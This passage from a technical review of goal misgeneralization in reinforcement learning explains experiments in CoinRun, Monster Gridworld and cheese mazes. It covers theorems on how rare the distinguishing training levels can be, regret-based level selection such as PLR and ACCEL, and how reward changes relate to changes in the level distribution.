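In the long test episodes, the agents often destroyed all the monsters. Those trained on 25-step episodes then kept collecting shields they no longer needed, so they got fewer apples. The agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200-step episodes. Once the monsters were gone, they picked up shields at about the same rate as an agent that moved at random. The reward for each event was the same in all three conditions, so experience of boards without monsters fixed the failure.

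The failure was only partial, since the agents trained on short episodes still collected some apples in the later part of the test. Shah and colleagues place their behaviour between the intended goal and a fixed preference for shields. Too little training does not seem to explain the failure, because every agent trained for at least 3 billion steps, by which time performance had levelled off. For each episode length, the researchers trained ten seeds, discarded the best and the worst, and averaged the other eight.

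Besides changing the situations the agent meets, longer episodes make it maximize total reward over 100 or 200 steps instead of 25, so it benefits for longer from destroying the monsters early. If anything, this should make shields more valuable at the start, so it is unlikely to explain why the agents trained on longer episodes collected fewer shields overall.

The agents in this experiment produced boards without monsters by playing well for long enough, so no one had to design them. In CoinRun and the maze, the researchers had to know to vary the reward's position, and they knew because they had designed the failure around it. Shah and colleagues see this as a core difficulty with more diverse training, because designers would have to anticipate every relevant kind of variety before deploying a system. They cite cases from image classification, including a program for assessing skin lesions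 that was more likely to call a lesion malignant if there was a ruler in the picture.

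## How many levels must separate the intended goal from the proxy?

Placing the coin at random in 2 percent of CoinRun's training levels made goal misgeneralization much less common. In 2025, Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied how small the share of levels that separate the intended goal from the proxy can be while still preventing misgeneralization. They proved two theorems about training when such levels are rare, then trained agents in three maze games with shares from 0.001 to 10 percent. When levels were drawn at random, the share needed differed about tenfold between games. It was usually smaller when the training program searched for levels where the agent did badly.

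### When a proxy policy is good enough

Training normally stops somewhat short of the best possible policy. To allow for this, Abdel Sadek and colleagues count a policy as near-optimal if its expected return on the training distribution is at most ε below the best achievable:

V^R(π; Λ_train) ≥ max_π′ V^R(π′; Λ_train) − ε

Longer or more effective training should make ε smaller, but an experimenter can't simply set it to a chosen value.

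The distinguishing share is α in training and β in deployment, meaning the situations the agent meets after training. The worrying case is when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1.

The theory also needs a measure of how much reward an agent can lose by pursuing the proxy goal. A level is *C-distinguishing* if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best return under the intended reward. Suppose the proxy goal is to reach the corner of a maze and the intended reward is for cheese that lies elsewhere. An agent could go to the corner and stay there, or go to the corner and then fetch the cheese. Both are optimal for the proxy goal, but staying in the corner loses the whole reward, while the detour only delays it. The first behaviour is enough to make the level distinguishing, even though the second loses less.

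Theorem 1 assumes that returns are scaled between 0 and 1, and that every training level is either C-distinguishing or non-distinguishing. If α ≤ ε, there is a policy that is near-optimal in training but pursues the proxy goal in deployment, where its return is more than βC below the best policy's.

The proof constructs such a policy, which pursues the proxy goal everywhere and, wherever possible, takes a route that lowers the return on the intended goal. By definition, the policy loses no return in non-distinguishing levels. It loses at most 1 in each distinguishing level, because returns lie between 0 and 1, so its average loss in training is at most α, which is within ε. In deployment, a share β of the levels is distinguishing and the policy loses more than C in each of them, so its average loss exceeds βC.

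For example, suppose a proxy-seeking policy earns 1 in every ordinary level and 0 in every distinguishing one, the intended policy earns 1 in every level, and a policy counts as near-optimal if its average is within ε = 0.05 of the intended policy's. If 2% of training levels are distinguishing (α = 0.02), the proxy-seeking policy averages 0.98 in training and counts as near-optimal. If 10% are (α = 0.10), it averages 0.90 and does not. If every deployment level is distinguishing (β = 1), it earns 0 in deployment.

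Raising α above ε still doesn't exclude every misgeneralizing policy. At α = 0.10, a policy that pursued the proxy in only half of the distinguishing levels would lose 0.05 on average and still pass. A policy that pursued a different proxy and lost only 0.3 in each distinguishing level would also pass, with an average loss of 0.03.

Theorem 1 shows what is possible but does not predict what an agent will learn. At α = 0.02 in the example, the intended policy also passes, with a higher return than the competing policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did not model the inductive biases that would help determine which of the two an agent learns. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* contains a similar possibility result for training environments that do not distinguish between two goals, a case comparable to α = 0.

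### Which policy training finds first

A theory of how training chooses between such policies appeared in 2026. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, studied an idealized learner that trades off a policy's regret against its complexity. Regret, G, is the gap between the policy's return and the best possible return. Leaving out smaller terms, the learner favours policies with a low value of

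n G + λ log n

where n is the number of recorded episodes it has learned from and λ is a measure of the policy's complexity. Since n grows much faster than log n, complexity matters most early in training and regret matters most later. The theory therefore predicts that training will move in stages from simple policies with high regret to complex policies with low regret.

Elliott and colleagues tested the prediction in a gridworld with cheese. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of the episodes and at a uniformly random location in the rest, so roughly two-thirds of the levels distinguished the goal of reaching the cheese from the proxy "go to the corner". The agent began by moving up and left with equal probability. It then learned to head for the top-left region, passing through the cheese if it could, and only later learned to go straight to the cheese. At each transition,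 its regret fell sharply and its estimated complexity rose. Even with this large share of distinguishing levels, the agent still went through a proxy-seeking stage, and ending training during that stage would have produced a misgeneralizing agent.

The formula also suggests how the required share might depend on the length of training. Suppose a proxy-seeking policy loses ℓ in each distinguishing level, which gives it an average regret of αℓ. Suppose too that the intended policy has no regret but is more complex by Δλ. The learner then favours the intended policy once

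α > Δλ log n / (n ℓ)

By this estimate, the required share of levels falls as training continues. It is higher when the intended goal is much more complex than the proxy, or when following the proxy loses little reward. This is a rough guide because the theory describes an idealized learner, which real networks may only partly resemble.

### Thresholds in three mazes

Abdel Sadek and colleagues based their three games on the mazes of Langosco and colleagues. The agent controls a mouse on a 13 × 13 grid with randomly placed walls, and each episode lasts at most 128 steps. The last column of the table shows roughly what share of levels had to be distinguishing before agents trained on randomly drawn levels stopped misgeneralizing.

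| Game | Reward | Proxy goal | Ordinary levels | Distinguishing levels | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | 1 for the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese anywhere | 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | 1 for the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish placed separately | 1% |
| Keys and Chests | 1 for each chest opened | Collect keys as well as chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | 10% |

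The labels "ordinary" and "distinguishing" are approximate. For example, walls sometimes cut the mouse off from the cheese, and on such a level no policy can do better than another.

The agents trained with PPO, as in the CoinRun series, on a new batch of levels in every round. Drawing levels at random from a fixed distribution is called *domain randomization*. The reward function was the same at every α, so each series tested a distribution intervention at several strengths. Training lasted 200 million steps, or 400 million in Keys and Chests. At 128 steps per level, 200 million steps cover about 1.6 million levels. About 16 of these would be distinguishing levels at the smallest share, and about 156,000 at the largest.

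The researchers then tested each agent on 256 distinguishing levels. Below the threshold, agents earned low returns on these levels but still did well on ordinary ones. In the two cheese games, they also scored highly when the researchers counted visits to the corner or the dish instead of cheese, so they had evidently kept their skills. Keys and Chests has no equally simple proxy score, so the researchers tracked how many keys the mouse was carrying, which rose as its true return fell.

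The thresholds are not sharp. For Cheese in the Corner, the researchers tested one trained policy from each condition on 122 versions of a single maze layout that differed only in the cheese's position. Policies trained with a higher α generally succeeded with the cheese in more positions, but some had blind spots, meaning they failed when the cheese was in particular squares. A blind spot would reduce training reward only slightly if the cheese was rarely there.

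In another experiment, the researchers rarely moved the cheese out of the corner, and when they did, they kept it within a small block around the corner. Neither CoinRun experiment had combined rare movements with small ones. When tested with cheese anywhere in the maze, agents trained by domain randomization did poorly at every block size the researchers tried.

In a three-seed test in Cheese on a Dish, longer training lowered the threshold slightly. With 0.1 percent distinguishing levels, agents misgeneralized after 200 million steps but gradually stopped doing so as training continued. At still lower shares, domain randomization did worse after 1,500 million steps than most regret-based methods did after 200 million. The idealized formula would predict something similar, since under it a tenfold smaller share requires more than ten times the experience, and this training was only 7.5 times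 as long.

### Why the thresholds differ

CoinRun's 2 percent is between the two maze thresholds. But it was only the smallest non-zero share tested, while the maze thresholds are roughly the shares at which the failure disappeared.

The average reward lost by following the proxy does not seem to explain why the CoinRun agents improved greatly while the maze agents still misgeneralized, because the losses were similar. With randomly placed coins in 2 percent of CoinRun levels, a policy of running past the coin lost less than 1 percent of the available reward. In Cheese in the Corner, a corner-seeking policy loses at most 1 percent of the maximum reward when α is 1 percent.

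One possible explanation is that CoinRun agents often bump into misplaced coins, but a mouse on its way to the corner may never enter the part of the maze where the cheese is. The CoinRun agents also trained on 100,000 fixed levels, so they could meet the same misplaced coin repeatedly, while the maze agents kept receiving new levels. Neither team tested these explanations, and the games also differ in their images and training settings.

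The high threshold in Keys and Chests may have a separate cause. With the discount factor of 0.999, a 30-step detour to collect unnecessary keys reduces the value of the next chest by only about 3 percent. The agent loses much more if it runs out of time before opening every chest it could have opened. If most detours reduce reward only slightly, it would take many distinguishing levels to make collecting too many keys noticeably worse, but this explanation is also untested.

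The threshold measured in a game also depends partly on how easily the agent can detect each object. The network in Cheese on a Dish receives the maze as a stack of grids marking object positions. In the main experiments, one grid marked the cheese and six identical grids marked the dish, which made the dish easier to learn about. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues used a single grid for the dish, agents trained by domain randomization were fairly robust even at small α. Adding dish grids made them much more likely to misgeneralize, even though the levels and the reward stayed the same.

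Brown and Young found related effects in agents trained to reach objects of a given colour and shape. The agents were more inclined to pursue new objects that shared the training goal's shape than ones that shared its colour. Langosco and colleagues saw the opposite in an agent trained on yellow lines, which usually preferred a yellow gem to a red line. Which feature dominates seems to depend on details of the set-up. Brown and Young also trained agents on two goals in succession. When the goals shared a feature, the agents placed much less value on the second goal's new feature. An agent that already earns reward by heading for a corner might similarly be slow to learn about the cheese, although the maze experiments mixed both kinds of level from the start.

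### Minimizing the worst-case regret

Theorem 1 applies when training maximizes average return, because an average gives little weight to rare levels. The alternative that Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose is to minimize regret on whichever distribution of levels makes it largest. The regret of a policy in one level is

G^R(π; θ) = max_π′ V^R(π′; θ) − V^R(π; θ)

The *minimax expected regret* objective can be pictured as a game between the agent and an adversary, which is another part of the training program. The adversary chooses a distribution of levels to maximize the agent's average regret, and the agent is trained to minimize it. In the invented example above, the adversary could choose only distinguishing levels and give the proxy-seeking policy a regret of 1, however rare those levels are in the original training distribution.

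Theorem 2 covers any policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the smallest achievable. Such a policy earns within ε of the best possible return on every distribution over the available levels, including the deployment distribution.

The proof relies on the agent being able to see which level it is in. Some policy is therefore optimal in every level, so the smallest achievable worst-case regret is 0. A policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε on the worst distribution, and therefore on every other. This bound does not depend on α. If the adversary falls η short of the largest possible regret, the bound on the loss rises by at most η.

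The guarantee is weaker when the agent cannot see the whole level. If two levels look identical to the agent but the cheese is behind the left door in one and the right door in the other, no policy can be optimal in both, so some regret is unavoidable. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) point out in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* that once the agent's worst-case regret is as low as it can get, the adversary samples only levels where regret can't fall any further. Learning can then stall even though the agent could still improve in other levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues avoided this problem in their mazes by showing the agent the whole grid.

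Choosing the levels with the lowest return is a poor way to find failures because it favors levels in which no policy can earn anything. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this in Cheese in the Corner, the cheese was unreachable in about 80 percent of the stored levels in most conditions, compared with about 18 percent of ordinary levels drawn at random. The agents received little useful training and performed poorly even on ordinary levels. Choosing levels by regret avoids this problem because regret is 0 in an impossible level.

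### Selecting levels by regret

Practical methods only approximate the minimax objective. These methods are forms of *unsupervised environment design*, which *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) describes as generating training environments that adapt to an agent's capabilities. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two of them.

*Prioritized level replay* (PLR) keeps a store of levels (4,096 in these experiments). In some rounds, the agent plays new levels from the training distribution without learning from them, and PLR stores those with the highest estimated regret. In other rounds, the agent trains on stored levels, and PLR updates their regret estimates. An agent that goes to the corner regardless of where the cheese is has almost no regret in ordinary levels it has mastered, but high regret in levels where the cheese is elsewhere. Levels with misplaced cheese therefore build up in the store, and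 the agent trains on them far more often than it would by chance.

ACCEL, a later method, also makes altered copies of levels from the store. In the main experiments, its edits added or removed walls or moved objects, but they could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. In Cheese in the Corner, for example, they did not move the cheese. Once ACCEL had found a distinguishing level, though, it could produce many similar ones.

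Both methods are distribution interventions because they change how often the agent trains on each level without changing the reward for each action. They still use that reward to compute regret, so it must be correct in the levels they select. The adversary can find levels where the agent falls short without identifying the proxy goal.

To find the regret in a level, the program needs to know the best possible return there. The researchers compared two ways of obtaining it. The *oracle* estimate computes the answer exactly from the layout of the maze, which is feasible only in simple games. The *max-latest* estimate uses the highest return that any episode in that level has produced so far during training:

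estimated regret = highest return so far − current average return

PLR and ACCEL, with either estimate, prevented goal misgeneralization in Cheese in the Corner when distinguishing levels had a 1 percent share, whereas domain randomization needed 10 percent. ACCEL with the oracle estimate did best, and was robust in all three games at every share above zero, down to 0.001 percent. PLR with the max-latest estimate was the least robust overall, because PLR can replay only levels it has already drawn, and few of those are distinguishing levels when such levels are very rare.

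Every method used the same number of steps to update the policy, but the regret-based methods also played extra episodes to evaluate levels, and their runs took roughly twice as long. The extended runs in Cheese on a Dish suggest that giving domain randomization twice the training might not have closed the gap.

### When the regret estimate is wrong

Keys and Chests was the exception, as ACCEL with the max-latest estimate did worse there than domain randomization, and the adversary failed to raise the share of distinguishing levels. The distinguishing levels contain only three chests, so the agent is unlikely to achieve a high return by luck. If it has never done well in a level, its highest return so far is too low, and so is the estimated regret.

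Suppose the best policy would earn 2.8 in a level, but the agent has never earned more than 1 and now averages 1. Its true regret is 1.8, while the max-latest estimate is 0. The program would discard the level as mastered, even though it is one of the most useful for training the agent. The misleading estimates seem to have hurt ACCEL more than PLR because ACCEL could generate further levels from them. The problem disappeared with the oracle estimate, which suggests that the estimate caused it, not the minimax objective.

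These methods generally have difficulty estimating regret. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) notes that computing it exactly is usually intractable because the optimal policy for each level is unknown. Estimation errors can direct training towards levels where the agent does badly by chance, or away from levels it could learn from. Some alternative estimates use the agent's own prediction of future reward, and *PACE* (2026) warns that errors in those predictions can distort the choice of levels. Such errors can occur in goal misgeneralization, as with the CoinRun critic, which valued the end of the level and ignored the coin.

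In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) also report that current regret estimates fail to identify challenging levels, and that the problem grows with the size of the environment. Their proposed replacement was better at identifying harder levels in their experiments. That is encouraging for goal misgeneralization, but a hard level does not necessarily separate the intended goal from the proxy. For example, a long maze with the cheese in the corner may be difficult to solve, but it rewards going to the corner as much as going to the cheese.

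A recent method for training language models on reasoning problems has a blind spot much like the one in Keys and Chests. *Frontier Learning* (2026) has the model attempt a problem n times and counts the successes, s. The estimated regret is 0 if s is 0, and otherwise

1 − s/n

If the model succeeds in two of eight attempts, the estimate is 0.75. If it never succeeds, the estimate is 0, on the grounds that the model can't learn anything from the problem. This is a sensible way to avoid impossible problems, but the method would also give low priority to a solvable problem if the model failed every attempt because it consistently pursued a proxy goal.

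### Starting with no distinguishing levels

Selecting levels by regret cannot help if no available level distinguishes the intended goal from the proxy, because a proxy-seeking policy then has no regret to detect. With α = 0, PLR had no distinguishing levels to select, and neither did ACCEL with the edits used in the main experiments.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore tested other kinds of edit. Each edit made 12 small changes to a level. In the *unrestricted* version, the last change moved the cheese to a random position or, in Keys and Chests, chose at random whether keys or chests would be scarce. ACCEL could now create distinguishing levels itself, and with either estimate of regret it filled its store with them even at α = 0. These edits could prevent goal misgeneralization even when the original training distribution contained no distinguishing levels.

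This depended on how levels were edited. A more restricted version of the edits also ended by changing the cheese or the keys and chests, but made the resulting level distinguishing only with probability α. When α was small, most edited copies of distinguishing levels became ordinary. This version did worse than the edits in the main experiments, which could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one but always kept copies of distinguishing levels distinguishing.

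The unrestricted edits worked even though no one had programmed in the fact that the agent was heading for the corner. However, the researchers had to let the editor move the cheese. If it could only have rearranged walls, the cheese would have stayed in the corner in every new maze.

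## What does a cure by broader training prove?

Suppose several agents pursue a proxy goal after training on one set of levels, while agents trained on a more varied set pursue the intended goal. If the reward function, network, learning algorithm and length of training were the same, the change in levels caused the difference in goals. The original levels allowed this learner to develop a proxy goal, but on the varied levels, pursuing the proxy lost enough reward for training to move away from it.

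This conclusion holds even if the original levels were not completely ambiguous. In Monster Gridworld, where agents trained on short episodes kept collecting shields they no longer needed, Shah and colleagues note that even the short episodes contained enough information to tell the two goals apart. But the agents lost so little reward by preferring shields in 25 steps that training did not remove the preference. Longer episodes cured the failure by making the evidence stronger.

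Langosco and colleagues compare the problem to *inverse reinforcement learning*, which tries to infer a reward function from behaviour. Some reward functions lead to the same behaviour in every environment, such as one that gives 10 for a coin and one that gives 100. Others lead to the same behaviour in the environments observed so far but would differ elsewhere. More varied levels can resolve only the second kind of ambiguity, the kind that matters for goal misgeneralization.

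### Relevant and irrelevant variety

A distribution intervention can fail because the experimenter varied the wrong thing. The original CoinRun experiment used 100,000 courses, and Shah and colleagues used roughly 100 million with the coin still at the end, but the failure occurred in both. Adding a thousand times more terrain did not train the agents to pursue the coin rather than the end of the course. Langosco and colleagues likewise write that preventing the failure takes "diversity of a different sort".

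A toy example by Shah and colleagues makes the distinction exact. An assistant learns to book flights by finding weights that explain a customer's past choices. It gives each flight a score

θ_cost × price + θ_stops × stops + θ_night × night

where night is 1 for a night flight and 0 otherwise. The customer, Alice, dislikes high prices, stops and night flights, and she dislikes stops most.

In her first recorded choice, Alice takes a non-stop night flight priced at 7 units. She turns down a one-stop night flight at 4 and a one-stop day flight at 8. In the second, she takes a non-stop night flight at 8 over a one-stop night flight at 5 and a one-stop day flight at 7. Each rejected flight puts a constraint on the weights. After simplification, the first choice gives

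3θ_cost ≥ θ_stops and θ_night ≥ θ_cost + θ_stops

and the second gives

3θ_cost ≥ θ_stops and θ_cost + θ_night ≥ θ_stops

The first constraint is the same both times because the prices changed but the difference between them did not, so that comparison taught the assistant nothing new. Alice's true weights for cost, stops and night flights, which are −1, −5 and −3, satisfy every constraint. So do the weights 1, −5 and 2, under which the assistant would seek out expensive night flights. Many more lists in which Alice pays extra to avoid a stop could still fit both sets of weights. A single choice between two non-stop day flights at different prices would rule out the wrong weights, because Alice would take the cheaper one.

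Training had a similar gap in the three-dimensional world where an agent learned to follow an expert partner. The order of the spheres changed between episodes, and the partner sometimes disappeared partway through, but while present it always visited the spheres in the correct order. Shah and colleagues mention a proposal from the agent's developers to train it with a wider range of partners, which would vary the partner's reliability. More sphere orders or more frequent disappearances might not have the same effect.

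A failed distribution intervention therefore doesn't rule out the training levels as the cause. Before ruling them out, an experimenter can run the failed agent on the new levels and compare its return with the best possible return there. If the two are nearly equal, the new levels barely penalize the proxy and were unlikely to change the agent's goal.

Finding the relevant feature is harder when nobody designed the failure. Shah and colleagues suggest a systematic search in which researchers take features that stayed fixed throughout training, vary them at test time, and estimate what fraction lead to goal misgeneralization. Experimenters could also use the results to choose which features to vary in the next round of training.

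### Testing inside and outside the training range

Langosco and colleagues describe their usual method as *zero-shot*, meaning that the agent never encounters the test environment during training. They make an exception for the series of agents trained with randomly placed coins. If the coin is placed at random in 2 percent of 100,000 training levels, about 2,000 of them are made in the same way as the test levels. The improvement shows that a small number of examples of a known problem can do much to fix it. It is weaker evidence about what the agents would do in situations not included in training.

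Shah and colleagues ran a harder test, in which they kept the coin in the rightmost 20 percent of the course during training and then tested the agents with coins placed anywhere. If the widest test range used 11 equally likely positions, from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 10, only three of them occurred in training. An agent that succeeded only at those three would collect about 27 percent of the coins, plus any it ran into by chance elsewhere. The agents did well across the whole range, so what they had learned carried over to new positions.

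The maze experiments gave more mixed results. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues kept the cheese within a block around the corner, agents trained on randomly drawn levels did poorly when the cheese was elsewhere, but some of those trained on levels selected for high regret did well. How far the goal generalizes evidently depends on both the range of cheese positions in training and how often the agent trains on the informative levels.

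Even the harder tests varied only the position of the reward. The maze agent that learned to reach a yellow diagonal line had already trained with the line in random places, so it couldn't rely on position as a proxy. It still preferred a yellow gem to a red line. A successful test outside the training range supports a claim about the feature that the experimenters varied, but the agent may still rely on other proxies.

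### New sights and new rewards

Adding random-coin levels to training both shows the agent coins in unfamiliar places and rewards it for touching them. Armstrong and colleagues came closest to separating these two changes in their 2023 paper. Their agent encountered random-coin levels but received no reward information from the game in those levels.

The paper uses a method called ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation). Two of its five authors, including Armstrong, worked at Aligned AI, the company behind ACE. The algorithm is proprietary and the paper does not explain how it works, so other researchers cannot easily check or reproduce the result.

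The ACE agent first trained on ordinary levels, where it learned which situations brought reward. It then explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins, moving mainly to the right, and saved images from the first 50 steps of each. ACE compared these images with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from the ordinary levels and produced two candidate reward functions. One corresponded to reaching the right-hand end of the level, and the other to getting the coin.

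A person then chose between the two candidates, using an image that showed what each rewarded. Armstrong and colleagues count this choice as one bit of information. The agent then trained for another 100,000 steps on random-coin levels, using the chosen candidate to compute its own rewards.

The ACE agent got the coin in 71.70 percent of the 50,000 test levels, compared with 59.13 percent for the standard agent. Using a different random sample of test levels would typically shift either figure by only about 0.2 percentage points, although differences between training runs could be larger. The ACE agent also went back for the coin in the level where the standard agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall.

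An agent can therefore improve without receiving the game's reward in the new levels, but seeing those levels was not enough by itself. An ordinary agent trained with PPO would have had no reward to learn from there, whereas ACE generated one. The human choice also indicated which goal was intended, as rewards for randomly placed coins do in ordinary training.

Armstrong and colleagues tested a "prudent" version without the human choice. It maximized the average of the two candidate rewards and got the coin in 65.42 percent of levels, improving half as much as the full method. This improvement required no new information about which goal was intended, though the agent still computed its own rewards in the new levels. They did not report training another agent for the same 100,000 steps with real rewards for random coins, which would have shown how much the game's own reward added.

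The ACE result also suggests that the ordinary levels had taught the system enough about coins to construct the right goal once it saw coins elsewhere, but had given it no reason to choose that goal over the proxy. Shah and colleagues discuss a related approach, in which a system keeps every function that fits its training data and defers to people when those functions disagree. They warn that the system may be too cautious if it acts only when all the functions agree.

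### A repaired skill or a changed goal

Broader training also gives the agent practice. If it starts collecting coins on high ledges, for example, it may have acquired a new skill, a new goal, or both.

The simplest check is to test agents from both kinds of training on the same random-coin levels and sort the episodes by whether the character gets the coin, reaches the end without it, or does neither. If broader training changed the goal, the added successes should mostly replace episodes in which the character ran past the coin to the end. If it repaired a skill, they should mostly replace episodes in which the character died or got stuck.

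The CoinRun papers do not provide this full comparison. Langosco and colleagues measured the two kinds of failure on different sets of levels. Armstrong and colleagues gave the percentage of levels in which each agent got the coin. They also showed a level where the standard agent stayed on the left, short of some monsters, while the ACE agent jumped straight to the coin. Improvements in levels like this are hard to classify because the standard agent never reached the end.

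The evidence is clearer in the two cheese games of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, where the misgeneralizing agents kept their skills. As the share of distinguishing levels grew, the agents' score for reaching the corner or the dish fell and their true return rose. This looks like a change of goal, because an agent that can reach the corner of a maze already has most of the skills it needs to reach the cheese.

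A distribution intervention can damage a skill. In the Keys and Chests game, agents trained only on distinguishing levels, where keys are plentiful, did worse on ordinary levels. Experimenters who want to broaden training should therefore add new levels and keep the old ones.

Langosco and colleagues' formal definition can make the same distinction, at least in a small gridworld. They built one set of paths that always led to the goal's old location, and another in which a policy moved at random until it reached a memorized path. They calculated a 0.9999 probability that an agent with a goal had produced the first set, and a probability of about 0.07 for the second. The researchers wrote these paths by rule, so the test validates the definition but does not measure how often trained agents fail in either way.

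The retraining test based on Shah and colleagues' definition of a capability applies here too. If the original agent quickly learns to succeed on the new levels, it probably had the skill already. The ACE agent's extra training fits this pattern because it lasted only 100,000 steps, or 0.05 percent of the 200 million used for the standard agent. That is very little time to learn to run and jump from scratch, though some of the gain could reflect better handling of obstacles.

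Sometimes the missing behaviour is so simple that a lack of skill is an unlikely explanation. In Tree Gridworld, another environment from Shah and colleagues, an agent earns reward by chopping trees, and new trees grow faster when more are standing. The agent learns continuously and the environment never resets. At first, it is so bad at chopping that getting faster always increases its reward. Once it becomes competent, it clears nearly all the trees and earns almost nothing for a long time. It eventually learns to chop only when seven or more trees are standing.

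The reward never changed, and the agent's own behaviour produced the new situations. Leaving trees alone took no special skill, since the untrained agent had rarely chopped any. The recovery therefore looks like a change in what the agent pursued, although the agent had much more training as well as new situations.

### A correct reward in the new levels

For training on new levels to cure goal misgeneralization, the reward must also be correct in those levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compare this assumption to a common one in research on image classifiers and other supervised systems that learn misleading correlations.

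If the intended policy and a proxy-seeking policy earn the same return in ordinary levels, the intended policy's overall advantage in training equals its advantage in the levels that distinguish the two policies, multiplied by the share of those levels, α, as in the CoinRun series. If the reward favours the proxy in those levels, its overall advantage is negative, and adding more of them strengthens the wrong goal.

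A partly wrong reward weakens the correction. Suppose the reward function gives 1 for the intended behaviour in a fraction q of the distinguishing levels, and 1 for the proxy behaviour in the rest. The intended policy's advantage is then α(2q − 1). With α = 0.10 and q = 0.90, the advantage is 0.08, the same as with a perfect reward and α = 0.08. At q = 0.50, the distinguishing levels give neither policy an overall advantage, however many are added.

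For example, designers might compute the reward with an image classifier trained only on images of coins next to the end wall. If the classifier fails to recognize coins elsewhere, placing them at random will not teach the agent to collect them. The designers might then conclude that coin position was irrelevant, even though the agent was never rewarded for collecting the coins they had moved.

The same dependence can make broader training look like a cure when it isn't. If the reward function wrongly rewards the proxy in the new levels, an agent that pursues the proxy will score well, and an experimenter who judges success by score alone would report that broader training had worked. Counting coins directly, or watching the agent, avoids this mistake. When such a check confirms the cure, it also gives some evidence that the reward was right in enough of the new levels.

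Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that future methods could treat the intended goal as uncertain in rare, distinguishing levels and encourage safe behaviour there. They assume that an agent can train in such levels once they are identified, for example in a simulator or in a world generated by another model. For cases where no such level is available before deployment, they point to other approaches, such as having the agent recognize unfamiliar situations and ask an expert what to do.

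### The learner's own biases

Even if training on new levels cures goal misgeneralization, the original levels were not its only cause, because the learner's inductive biases also helped determine which goal it learned. Langosco and colleagues call goal misgeneralization unavoidable in CoinRun and their mazes if those biases do not match the intended behaviour.

The CoinRun agent consists of an *actor*, which chooses actions, and a *critic*, which valued the end of the level with or without a coin. The two share most of their image-processing network and learn from the same episodes. To see what each had learned, the researchers made the wall at the end of the course permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and continued to the right. In a typical episode, however, the critic's value estimate peaked just before the agent passed through the wall, at the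 spot where the coin would have been in training.

The actor apparently learned "move right", while the critic valued being at the wall. The same levels and rewards produced both proxies. Langosco and colleagues conclude that the actor and critic have different inductive biases. They also propose changing the inductive bias of the agent that preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as an alternative to more varied training.

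Abdel Sadek and colleagues changed a bias directly by varying the number of grids marking the dish in Cheese on a Dish. An experimenter who started with six grids could have reduced the failure either by adding distinguishing levels or by removing five grids.

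## Why are the two interventions confused?

A reward intervention replaces the reward function R, and a distribution intervention replaces the distribution of levels Λ. People confuse the two partly because the vocabulary is loose, and partly because reinforcement learning combines R and Λ into a single average, so changing R can affect that average in the same way as changing Λ.

### The reward function and the rewards received

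Langosco and colleagues put the coin in random places in some CoinRun training levels but left the reward function alone. An agent that ran safely to the right-hand end always received a reward of 10 on the original levels, but sometimes received nothing on the new ones. Because the rewards agents received changed, it is easy to mistake this intervention for a change to the reward function.

A reward function assigns a reward to every step an agent could take in any level, including levels that never appear in training. The rewards an agent receives come only from the steps it actually took, so they also depend on the levels and on the agent's behaviour.

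A rough calculation shows how the two can differ. The standard agent that Armstrong and colleagues tested seemed to ignore coins but still ran into about 59 percent of the randomly placed ones. If a similar agent never fails when the coin is at the end, placing the coin randomly in 2 percent of the levels lowers its average reward from 10 to about 9.92. The table compares this change with two changes to the reward function.

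| Change to training | Reward function | Average reward for running to the end |
|---|---|---|
| Place the coin at random in 2% of levels | Same | Falls from 10 to about 9.92 |
| Cut the coin's value to 9.92 in every level | Different | Falls from 10 to 9.92 |
| Reward the coin instead of the end wall, on standard courses | Different | Stays at 10 |

Moving the coins reduces this agent's average reward by the same amount as cutting their value, but only moving them gives the agent an incentive to change its behavior. Cutting their value reduces every policy's return by the same proportion. Moving the coins reduces the return from running to the end, while a policy that seeks the coin earns about as much as before.

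The last row is the hypothetical case in which designers first reward the agent for touching the end wall, then correct the mistake by rewarding it for getting the coin. Because the coin is next to the wall on every standard course, the agent gets its reward of 10 at almost the same moment under either rule. The correction to the reward function is real, but it barely changes the training data.

### Multiplying rewards or redrawing levels

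Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes the return averaged over levels:

V^R(π; Λ) = Σ_θ Λ(θ) V^R(π; θ)

Each level adds its probability multiplied by the policy's return there to the total expected return. Doubling the return on a level adds as much to the total as doubling the level's probability, so larger rewards in a level can substitute for more frequent training on it. The derivation below is not from the experimental papers, but it needs only the definition of expected return that Abdel Sadek and colleagues use.

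Suppose an experimenter multiplies every reward in level θ by a positive number w(θ), which can differ from level to level. The state must show which level the agent is in, or the reward function could not apply the right multiplier. Since return is a sum of rewards, the return in level θ grows by the same factor, and the average becomes

V^{wR}(π; Λ) = Σ_θ Λ(θ) w(θ) V^R(π; θ)

Now let Z = Σ_θ Λ(θ) w(θ), and define a new distribution of levels

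Λ_w(θ) = Λ(θ) w(θ) / Z

Dividing by Z makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Substituting Λ_w into the average gives

V^{wR}(π; Λ) = Z V^R(π; Λ_w)

Z is positive and the same for every policy, so multiplying the rewards ranks all policies in the same order as keeping the rewards and redrawing the levels in proportion to Λ(θ)w(θ). In particular, the same policies are optimal.

For example, suppose that 2 percent of training levels have a misplaced coin, and an experimenter makes the coin worth 100 in those levels but leaves it at 10 elsewhere. Then Z = 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 10 = 1.18, and the misplaced-coin levels count as if they made up 0.2/1.18 of the total, or about 17 percent. In general, multiplying the rewards by w in a share α of the levels gives an effective share of

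αw / (1 − α + αw)

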